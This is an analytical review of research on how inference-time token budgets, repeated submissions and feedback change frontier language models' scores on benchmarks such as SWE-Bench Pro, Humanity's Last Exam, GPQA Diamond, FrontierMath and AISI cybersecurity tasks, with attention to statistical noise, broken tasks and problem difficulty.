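On the ARC leaderboards, the price, the harness and the amount of practice on similar puzzles can change along with the compute. A budget sweep avoids most of this by keeping the models, tasks and harness the same and varying only how many tokens an attempt may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI ran such sweeps across software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier AISI data on cybersecurity.

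### The set-up

The main experiment tests six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. The models are Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. TerminalBench 2.0 contains command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro tests changes to real software projects, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert questions from many fields. HealthBench Hard contains difficult medical conversations, which another model grades against criteria that physicians wrote.

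The token budget was 5 million per run on HLE, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on the other three. The cybersecurity data came from 71 short tasks, limited to 50 million tokens, and from The Last Ones, one long simulated attack on a company network, limited to 100 million.

These budgets include the history that an agent rereads at every turn, so 10 million tokens is less work than it sounds. An agent that rereads 130,000 tokens each turn uses up the whole budget in fewer than 80 turns. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary, a technique called context compaction. This lets a run continue after it would otherwise have filled the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once).

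Each model attempted every task five times with oracle feedback and five times without. With feedback (on HealthBench, a point score), a run ended at the first fully correct answer. Without it, the model received the same acknowledgement whatever it submitted. In both conditions, the model then received a prompt to refine its answer or try something different, up to 999 times. A separate model stopped the run if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

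The sweep caps reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call, so it measures the effect of more turns and more answers but provides little evidence about longer reasoning within a single call.

### From runs to a curve

On most of the benchmarks, a run counts as a success from the moment the model first submits a correct answer. For run i, let s_i be 1 if any submission was correct and 0 if none was, and let κ_i be the number of tokens used by the time of the first correct one. The run's curve is

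S_i(t) = s_i if t ≥ κ_i, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark's curve is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. On HealthBench, s_i is the highest score of any submission. Suppose a model submits a wrong answer after 200,000 tokens, a correct one after 3 million and another wrong one after 4 million. The run scores 0 until 3 million tokens and 1 from then on, even though the model's last answer was wrong. The curve can therefore never fall, so it can't show when extra compute makes answers worse.

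To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues calculated its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2).

A rise in accuracy from 60% to 61.5% over the last doubling of the budget gives a slope of about 5 points per tenfold increase, since log₁₀(2) is about 0.30. The paper calls anything under 1 point weak growth.

With this little data, one or two lucky runs can decide which side of that threshold a curve falls on. On SWE-Bench Pro, each curve averages 500 runs (100 tasks, five runs each). One success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.7, which counts as a plateau, and two give 1.3, which doesn't. FrontierMath has only 60 runs per curve, so a single late success gives a slope of 5.5. The measure can still separate a clearly rising curve from a flat one, but its sensitivity near the threshold may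 be why SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. Opus 4.5 was above the threshold only without feedback, and Opus 4.6 only with it.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy evaluators miss by stopping at their usual budgets. They had to estimate some of these budgets, because 42 of the 61 published sources in their survey gave no token limit. For TerminalBench, which limits time, and SWE-Bench Pro, which limits turns, they checked how many tokens their own runs had used by the time they reached the published limits. Where the usual budgets covered a range, they measured the gain from its upper end.

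| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Cap | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

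The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets. The ± figures, presumably the spread across the six models, are nearly as large as the gains or larger. A particular model could therefore improve by almost nothing on FrontierMath or HLE, or by about twice the average.

TerminalBench's slope is nearly as steep as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. Its entry in the gains column is small only because its usual budget was already close to the cap. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench were flat over the ranges in the table. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

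AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a much larger gain for software, about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Most of the difference arises because 1 million tokens is near the bottom of the usual range for both benchmarks, while the table starts from the top. For a typical TerminalBench task, the lower starting point is closer to normal practice. The top of the range, 7.3 million tokens, corresponds to the longest time limit for any task, 3.3 hours, but the median task allows 15 minutes.

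The 25% is also probably a relative increase. The same passage reports a rise of about 22% on HLE up to 5 million tokens. If that figure comes from the same runs, it can't mean 22 percentage points, because the whole gain from 64,000 tokens was only 11.9 points and the curve never falls. A relative rise of 22% to the average HLE score of 41.7% would be a gain of 7.5 points, which is consistent with that total. If the 25% is relative too, TerminalBench rose from about 53% to 66%, or 13 points for ten times the tokens.

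### Why SWE-Bench Pro is flat

On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of runs with feedback and 7.9% of runs without it used up the budget, so nearly doubling the limit could affect only a small minority of runs. With feedback, 68.7% of runs ended in a correct answer and 31.0% ended because the model kept repeating itself. The flat stretch mostly shows that the models had run out of new things to try, or that the repetition rule stopped them before they had run out.

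Flaws in the benchmark may also hold the scores down. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. Of those, reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 to be broken and human engineers judged 249 to be, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject working programs. On such a task, oracle feedback would mark a model's correct program as wrong, and more compute would only produce more rejected programs.

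Impossible tasks can't be the whole reason the six models scored near 70%. The models averaged 67.3% with one run and 70.1% when they split the same budget over ten runs, close to the 70% limit that would apply if 30% of the tasks were impossible. But OpenAI also reports that the best models have reached 80.3% on the full public set. Some broken tasks have tests that are too weak rather than too strict, so a model can pass with an incomplete program.

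TerminalBench had similar faults. In May 2026, a new release (Terminal-Bench, 2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in the version that the AISI study used. Eight of the 28 had allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. After the repairs, no task remained unsolved. The study also cut off any command that ran for more than three minutes. A model that needs to compile a large program can't get past either limit by using more tokens.

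Later versions of the benchmark address this. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never use up.

### More answers, with and without feedback

Letting a model answer again raised scores on all five benchmarks. The table compares the first submission with the best result over the run. Its last two columns compare one run with the full budget against ten runs with a tenth of the budget each.

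| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | One run with the full budget | Ten runs sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |

Oracle feedback made a statistically clear difference to the final success rate on only two benchmarks, HLE and SWE-Bench Pro, with by far the largest effect on HLE. HLE answers are short, so a model told that its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another, and scores kept improving over 12 or 13 submissions. McFadyen and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions, where a model could have guessed each option in turn.

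On TerminalBench, feedback mostly reduced the number of submissions the models needed. They reached 90% of the total gain by the fifth submission with feedback and by the fourteenth without it. An agent on this benchmark can already run its program and read the error messages, which is probably why the examiner's verdict adds less there than on HLE.

Feedback that an agent gets by running its own code can change which method works best. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several methods at equal token budgets on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens, writing several independent programs solved 80% of the tasks, and a loop that revised one program after feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the independent programs solved 78%, and the loop solved 93%. Reasoning without feedback solved 73%. One task is worth 6.7 points, so only the large differences are meaningful.

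On HealthBench, resubmitting adds about 14 points, but a larger budget adds almost nothing. This is probably because the answers are short. Models made 90% of the gain within three submissions, which probably fit into the usual 16,000 tokens. The two analyses also score the benchmark differently. The budget analysis uses the continuous score, while the resubmission analysis converts it to pass or fail at 0.38, so a small improvement near that threshold can turn a fail into a pass.

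### Credit for any correct submission

The scoring rule matters most in the runs without feedback. A run counts as a success if any of its answers is correct, even though nothing indicates to the model or a user which one that is. The resulting curve measures how often the model produced the right answer at least once, which is closer to pass@k than to the accuracy a user would see.

McFadyen and colleagues checked this by scoring the first or last submission instead of the best one. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it, so the last submission was as good as the best. A small pilot suggests that another model could pick the right submission often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks. Without such a selector, the no-feedback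 gains in the table are upper limits for practical use.

### One long run or ten short ones

Ten short runs scored higher on average than one long run on every benchmark, but on three of them the advantage appeared only near the cap. It began at about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on HLE, but required 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench, at least 9 million on FrontierMath and at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Below those budgets, a tenth of the total was too few tokens for an agent to make progress.

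The comparison gives a single run and ten runs the same total token allowance, but they may not have used the same number of tokens. On HLE without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the model repeated its answer, so a single run rarely came close to using its 5 million tokens. Ten runs can use far more of the allowance because each one starts afresh. Part of their 19-point advantage on HLE may therefore come from using more tokens, rather than from using the same compute more effectively.

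Grading errors also weaken the HealthBench figure. The study graded HLE and HealthBench answers with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked a sample of its marks against two stronger models. On HLE, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers. On HealthBench, the differences between its marks and the stronger models' had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, with errors in both directions.

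The result for ten runs depends on the best of ten marks, and the best of several noisy marks tends to be too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of the best mark. If the ten answers were equally good and their errors were independent and normally distributed, the best mark would be about 0.37 too high, nearly as much as the pass mark of 0.38. The errors cluster by task, so the real bias is smaller, but it could still account for a good part of the 28-point gain.

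*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) also examines when an agent should continue and when it should start again. It tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and rated their solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Taking the best of several independent attempts gains exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. This is because, if eleven attempts are equally likely to be the best, the odds are ten to one that the best is among the first ten rather than the eleventh.

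At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing an attempt helped more than starting a new one. Their solutions kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but with the benchmarks pooled, every system's rate of gain had fallen below 400 points by the largest budgets. Beyond that point, extra tokens would have been better used on more independent attempts, provided someone could tell which attempt was best.

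### The cybersecurity tasks

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests by AISI and the security company Irregular, each using its own private cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. Models released in November 2025 kept gaining at large budgets, where older models gained less.

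About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved at 50 million. That is about 11 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, close to the slope on FrontierMath, although the AISI figure counts tasks that a model solved at least once and the FrontierMath figure counts successful runs. In the later study, all ten models were still improving on these tasks at 50 million tokens.

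Even with the high limit, the average run cost about $10 and none cost as much as $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for the easier tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Both organisations also plotted the cost per success, including the cost of failed runs. It is very high at small budgets, where almost every run fails, and drops as successes appear. It then rises again because the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. Evaluators estimating the cost of an attack need the lowest point on this curve, but testing what a model can do at all requires a budget well above that point.

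AISI says its samples are large enough to show the rise but too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it can't separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding program. It also left open whether the pattern would hold outside cybersecurity. In the later results, scores kept rising on TerminalBench but not on HealthBench, which partly answers that question.

The Last Ones provides thinner evidence because it is a single task with five runs per model. It simulates a 32-step attack and is scored by the share of steps completed. AISI reports that no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Two of the five models levelled off before 100 million. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, probably did so because it got stuck early, and Mythos Preview, the newest, probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

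By the time AISI published *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations needed hundreds of millions of tokens. The post introduces a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs, but each run on a hard task still has to be long.

### Twelve problems and one scaffold

The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. All 12 are public. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, ten come from the main set and two from a harder one, and the other 326 problems are private. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may have seen the public problems in training. Faulty problems are another risk, since Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark in June 2026.

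A larger test found a smaller effect at lower budgets. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Greg Burnham ran GPT-5 on 290 private problems. It scored 25% with a limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% with a limit of a million. At the lower limit, it ran out of tokens on only 3% of the problems. So at most 3 of the 4 points can come from problems it couldn't finish within that limit, and the rest is due to chance or to the model working differently when told of the higher limit.

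Burnham then repeated the larger run until he had 32 runs. The share of problems that GPT-5 solved at least once rose from 29% to 46%, but the gains shrank. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points, a slope of 18 points per tenfold increase in runs, while going from 16 to 32 added 1.5, a slope of 5. He also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none. He expects the curve to level off below 50%, so more runs would eventually stop helping GPT-5 on this benchmark. That makes gains within a single long run more interesting, if the 12-problem result holds up on a larger set.

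The AISI study also used only one scaffold, a simple agent loop, which makes the comparison consistent but may suit some models better than others. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gives a sense of how much the scaffold can matter. It tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2, a plain command-line scaffold, and in OpenAI's Codex. The full model scored 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex. GPT-5.4 mini went from 38.3% to 50.7%, and GPT-5.4 nano from 37.4% to 52.1%.

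Changing the scaffold added 4 to 15 points, while nearly doubling the token budget on the same benchmark added 0.3. The scaffold change also reversed the ranking of the two smaller models.

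## Graduate science questions and expert exams

Models have fewer ways to use extra compute on exam questions than on software tasks. They usually have no program to run or error message to read, so they can only reason for longer or answer again. Most of the evidence comes from GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge across many fields.

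### GPQA Diamond

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 four-option multiple-choice questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access scored 34%, spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. People with a PhD in the field, or working towards one, scored 65%. Experts scored 81.3% on the Diamond subset, which keeps 198 questions that the experts agreed on and most non-experts got wrong.

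Random guessing scores 25%, which makes the accuracy gains from extra compute look smaller. If a model can solve a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is s + (1 − s)/4. A 9-point rise in score therefore means the model can solve another 12% of the questions.

In early results, extra compute raised a given model's accuracy modestly. OpenAI's o1 announcement in September 2024 reported 77.3% for a single attempt and 78.0% for a majority vote over 64 attempts. In January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues reported in *s1* that making their open model, s1-32B, continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped raised its accuracy from 56.6% to 59.6%, a gain of six questions.

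Also in 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research, tested nine models five times each. GPT-4o averaged 48.1% but found the right answer at least once in five attempts on 74.2% of the questions. The best reasoning model, o3-mini, averaged 77.7%. Balachandran and colleagues took the small gap between 74.2% and 77.7% as a sign that a conventional model is very likely to produce at least one line of reasoning as accurate as the best reasoning model's. But five random guesses would include the right option 76% of the time, so GPT-4o's 74.2% is not evidence of hidden ability.

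The *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard (2026) from Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists several models at two settings, with the number of tokens per question. The table also includes GPT-6 Astra at its two highest effort levels, from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

| Model and settings | Lower setting | Higher setting | Points per tenfold increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 67.4% (1,760 tokens) | 75.3% (13,570 tokens) | 8.8 |
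| Grok 3 Mini, two entries | 73.0% (3,600 tokens) | 79.3% (8,170 tokens) | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking off and on | 79.6% (1,960 tokens) | 85.9% (10,490 tokens) | 8.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh and max | 96.3% | 96.1% | – |

Vals AI doesn't label the two Grok entries, but they are presumably its low and high effort settings. The 2025 models gained 6 to 8 points from more reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra gained nothing from its last increase in reasoning. These gains are rough estimates, because a score near 75% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. Vals AI also lists one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash twice, at 81.6% and 76.5%, although both runs used about 6,300 tokens per question.

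GPQA Diamond saturated in early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February, scored 95.5% in Vals AI's tests, and no newer model Vals AI had tested by September beat that score. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* describes GPQA as "clearly saturated". Longer answers explain little of the rise in scores. At about 5,000 tokens per question, o1 scored 73.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, scored 95.2%.

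The remaining errors may reflect flaws in the test more than limits of the models. The benchmark catalogue labindex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the 198 questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. GPT-6 Astra's answers differ from the answer key on only about seven. If the estimate is right, the model gives the expected answer even to many invalid questions. It may be picking the most plausible option, or it may have been trained on the questions and answers, which have been public for years.

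### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, and 41% of them are in mathematics. About three-quarters require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with five or more options. Random guessing would therefore score less than 5%.

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, which organised *Humanity's Last Exam*, accepted a question with an exact answer only if every model they tried, including GPT-4o and o1, got it wrong. They accepted a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). This filter lowered the first scores, 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, so part of the later rise only reverses its effect. On the text-only questions, o3-mini, which was not part of the filter, scored 13.4%, compared with 7.8% for o1.

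The answer key is less reliable than GPQA's. The organisers told reviewers that they needn't verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. In a later audit of 200 questions, experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4%. Disagreement doesn't prove an error, but if every disputed answer were wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%. A 2025 analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers' article in *Nature*, reports disagreement of about 18% in biology, chemistry and health when several reviewers check each question, or 25% if a single dissenter counts as disagreement.

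Scores have risen quickly despite this. In the organisers' own tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% and GPT-5 reached 25.3%. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports that the best score on the public leaderboard was about 38% in February 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% with tools when it announced Claude Fable 5.2.

The first part of this rise came mostly from new models. o1 and GPT-5 received the same prompt, but each model decided how long to reason, so the 17-point gain between them includes the effect of any extra reasoning by GPT-5. It may also reflect some exposure to the questions, which have been public since early 2025. For that reason, the organisers list models released after the exam separately and keep a private set of questions to check for overfitting.

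The last 36 points, from 38% to 74.2%, came from newer models, tools and probably longer runs, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed. Simple web searches helped little at first. The organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with search, removed those with easily found answers, and saw almost no change in scores. A 2026 agent can do much more with tools, such as reading a series of papers or running code on the mathematics questions. It might also find the published answers. The 74.2% is a poor guide to what longer reasoning alone can achieve.

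The AISI budget sweep allowed no tools on HLE. Larger total budgets raised scores by 11.9 points on average, far less than the whole rise in scores since early 2025.

The organisers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's announcement of its Intelligence Index v5. If the refinement removed most of the disputed answers, the highest achievable score is higher than on the original set, and accuracy should keep rising with compute for longer before it levels off.

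### The peak at 16,000 tokens

One HLE result seems to contradict the budget sweep. For the *Nature* article, the organisers grouped the answers of six reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by length. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of length up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell. McFadyen and colleagues mention this peak when they explain their limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Yet in their sweep, HLE scores kept rising well beyond 64,000 tokens, in some cases up to the 5-million-token cap.

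The two studies measured different quantities. The organisers looked at the length of a single answer and let each model decide how long to reason, so their chart compares short answers to some questions with long answers to others. McFadyen and colleagues varied the total number of tokens in a run, kept the limit on each call fixed, and let the model submit new answers.

The organisers conclude that a larger reasoning budget is not always best, but their chart can't establish this, because models reason longest about the questions that are hardest for them. If a model uses 8,000 tokens on each ordinary question and gets 30% right, then uses 32,000 on each hard one and gets 10% right, the chart shows accuracy falling by 20 points as answers get longer. But if the model would have got only 5% of the hard questions right by stopping at 16,000 tokens, the extra reasoning doubled its score on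 them. Accuracy could still peak at some budget, as it did at 12,000 tokens in *When More Thinking Hurts*, which, unlike the chart, varied the budget.

Even if accuracy per call peaks at 16,000 tokens, a 5-million-token run can include dozens or hundreds of calls, each of which can produce a new answer. With oracle feedback, about 24% of first answers were correct, but 49.5% of runs eventually reached a correct answer. Without feedback, the success rate rose only from about 24% to 33%, even though a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

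The gain beyond 64,000 tokens was also larger with oracle feedback, at 15.5 points compared with 8.3 without it. Without feedback, five of the six models had levelled off before 5 million tokens, and only Opus 4.6 was still improving. Much of the continued rise therefore depends on feedback.

### Does reasoning help with recall?

A common explanation for uneven returns is that reasoning helps a model derive an answer but can't supply a fact it never learned. If so, extra reasoning should help most in mathematical subjects. As a first test, the table shows Balachandran and colleagues' GPQA Diamond results by subject, averaged for four conventional models and five reasoning models.

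| Subject | Questions | Conventional models | Reasoning models | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 64.3% | 91.3% | 27.0 | 76% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 44.6% | 62.0% | 17.4 | 31% |
| Biology | 19 | 52.1% | 67.4% | 15.3 | 32% |

All five reasoning models passed 90% in physics, but none reached 75% in chemistry or biology. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that many physics questions can be split into simple mathematical steps, whereas chemistry and biology depend more on knowledge or on specialised steps such as breaking down a reaction. The models used more tokens in chemistry than in physics. o3-mini, for example, used about 11,100 tokens per chemistry question and 3,300 per physics question, but scored 26 points lower in chemistry.

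These results support a weaker version of the explanation. Reasoning models scored higher in every subject, including by 17 points in chemistry, so reasoning is useful outside physics too. The two groups also differ in their underlying models and training, not only in reasoning. The biology scores are based on only 19 questions, so a single answer changes a score by more than 5 points.

HLE covers more subjects, but its results fit the explanation less well. The table shows scores on the text-only questions from Phan and colleagues.

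| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.3% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 18.6% |
| Physics | 1.5% | 6.9% | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Chemistry | 2.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Biology and medicine | 5.0% | 8.1% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Humanities | 2.6% | 8.8% | 10.4% | 5.2% |

o3-mini fits the explanation well. It beat GPT-4o by 16 points in mathematics and by less than 3 in the humanities. But o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did at least as well in the humanities as in mathematics. The filter can explain this for o1, because the organisers had already rejected the exact-answer questions that it solved, and these may have been disproportionately mathematical. It can't explain DeepSeek-R1's scores in the same way, because that model wasn't part of the filter.

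Model size may matter as much as reasoning here. o3-mini is presumably small, with less room to store facts, while DeepSeek-R1 is very large. A small model trained heavily on mathematics would do well in mathematics and badly in the humanities even if reasoning helped equally with both.

Subject is also a rough guide to question type. Predicting the product of a chemical reaction can require many steps of reasoning, and a physics question can depend on one obscure constant. A better test would be to sort questions by whether their answers follow from widely known facts, then run the same model on both groups with several amounts of inference compute.

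The low chemistry scores of 2025 did not last. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves about seven errors. Even if all of them were in chemistry, it would have scored about 92% in that subject. Wider knowledge, better training and longer reasoning could each have contributed to the improvement.

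## How returns depend on the difficulty of the problem

A benchmark score averages over problems that respond very differently to extra compute. The model may already solve some of them almost every time and fail others at any practical compute budget. To see where extra compute helps, researchers group the problems by difficulty and measure each group separately. The results depend partly on how they define difficulty.

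### Ways to define difficulty

One way to measure a problem's difficulty is by how rarely the model solves it. This is partly circular, because the model's success rate also determines how much repeated attempts help. The table shows this relationship, assuming independent attempts and a perfect checker.

| Success rate per attempt | Solved within ten attempts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | ~100% | 10 |
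| 50% | 99.9% | 50 |
| 10% | 65% | 55 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1 |

The gain peaks at about 70 points, when the success rate is near 23%. So with repeated sampling, any test sorted this way will show the largest gains in the middle, whatever the model or subject.

This measure of difficulty also depends on the model. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solves 76.2% of the MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time. If researchers split the test into five equal groups by difficulty, the easiest three groups and most of the fourth would consist of problems this model solves that often. The paper instead uses fixed thresholds and calls a problem hard if the model solves it less than 10% of the time.

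Human ratings of difficulty avoid the circularity. Omni-MATH, for example, sorts 4,428 competition problems into ten levels. But people and models don't always struggle with the same problems, so these ratings may predict the effect of compute less well.

The time a task takes humans is a useful measure of its difficulty because it has a natural unit and ranges from seconds to weeks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares this measure with how difficult tasks are for AI, using 228 tasks from METR. Human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, although the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

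Researchers can vary the difficulty of program-generated puzzles by changing their size, but larger puzzles are not always harder. In 3SAT, a logic puzzle, the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Random 3SAT puzzles are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable. Puzzles with half as many clauses usually have many solutions, and it is usually easy to show that puzzles with twice as many have none.

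### The best use of a fixed budget

The best-known study of difficulty is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a month before o1. The researchers tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems. They estimated the model's success rate on each problem from 2,048 samples and sorted the problems by that rate into five equal bins. These bins predicted the effect of extra compute better than the difficulty ratings that came with the problems.

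They then compared two ways of searching for a solution. Both use a verifier, which is a model trained to score the steps of a solution. Best-of-N writes N complete solutions and picks the one with the best score. Beam search scores partial solutions after every step and continues only the best ones. On the two easiest bins, beam search did worse as the budget grew, apparently because it found bad solutions that the verifier scored too highly, such as some padded with repetitive steps. On the third and fourth bins, it consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest bin, neither method made much progress.

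In a second experiment, Snell and colleagues divided 128 answers between independent attempts and successive revisions of earlier answers. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, and a mixture worked best on harder ones. This makes sense if the first answer to an easy problem is nearly right, while a hard problem may need a different approach. When revising, the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers picked an answer from the whole chain of revisions instead of taking the last.

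Choosing the best method for each difficulty bin matched best-of-N with up to four times less compute, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. This comparison excludes the 2,048 samples used to measure each problem's difficulty, eight times the largest search budget. The experiment shows that the best method depends on difficulty, but a user with a new problem couldn't have saved compute this way.

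The same study compared extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. For a fair comparison, the smaller model also gets the compute saved in training. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, and R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number used in training, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R.

Suppose the larger model has 14 times as many parameters as the smaller one, and both get the same total compute for pretraining and inference. The smaller model can then use about 258 times its usual inference compute if the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens is 0.16, but only 16 times if the ratio is 22. Extra inference compute usually gave higher accuracy than the larger model on easier problems and under light use, while the larger model usually did better on the hardest problems and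 under heavy use.

The finding of a small gain on the hardest bin is partly circular, because the bin consists of problems the model almost never solved. The larger model's advantage there is more informative, because it means that some of these problems were solvable but more training compute was a better way to solve them. The details are dated, since PaLM 2 needed special training to revise its answers, and reasoning models now do this within a chain of thought.

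### Puzzles of graded size

Balachandran and colleagues avoided the circularity by controlling the size of the puzzles. In their travelling-salesman test, the model must find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The test has eight levels, from 6 cities with 60 possible routes to 13 cities with about 240 million.

All nine models began to struggle beyond 10 cities. Larger puzzles needed more search, and the reasoning models used more tokens on them up to about 11 cities. Beyond that, their token use levelled off while accuracy kept falling.

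Calling a model repeatedly helped only on small puzzles. With up to 256 calls, GPT-4o's score rose from 42% to 95% on a set of 100 easy puzzles, nearly as high as o1's, but barely changed on a hard set. Both scores count a puzzle as solved if any of the answers is right. On these puzzles, a user could come close to those scores by keeping the shortest route, since it must be the best possible route if any of the answers is.

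Accuracy fell faster on some tasks than on others. In a calendar-planning test, models had to find a meeting time that satisfied many constraints. As the constraints tightened, token use kept rising and accuracy held up better than on the travelling-salesman test. On 3SAT, o3-mini averaged 96.1%, compared with 56.4% on the travelling-salesman test. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that 3SAT is easier because a model can check a solution clause by clause, whereas checking that a route is the shortest is as hard as finding it. The size of the search may matter just as much, since their largest 3SAT puzzles have 15 variables and so only 32,768 possible answers.

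### Tokens against human time

Most real tasks have no such measure of size, so AISI used the time a task takes a person. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, it found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. This minimum follows a power law, with a task that takes a person h minutes needing about c·h^b tokens, where c is a constant and the exponent b is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend.

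| Exponent b | Tokens for a task ten times longer | Tokens per minute of human time | Task length reached with ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | half as many | 27 times as long |
| 0.85 | 7 times as many | 0.7 times as many | 15 times as long |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | the same | 10 times as long |

If a one-hour task needs a million tokens, a ten-hour task needs between 5 and 10 million.

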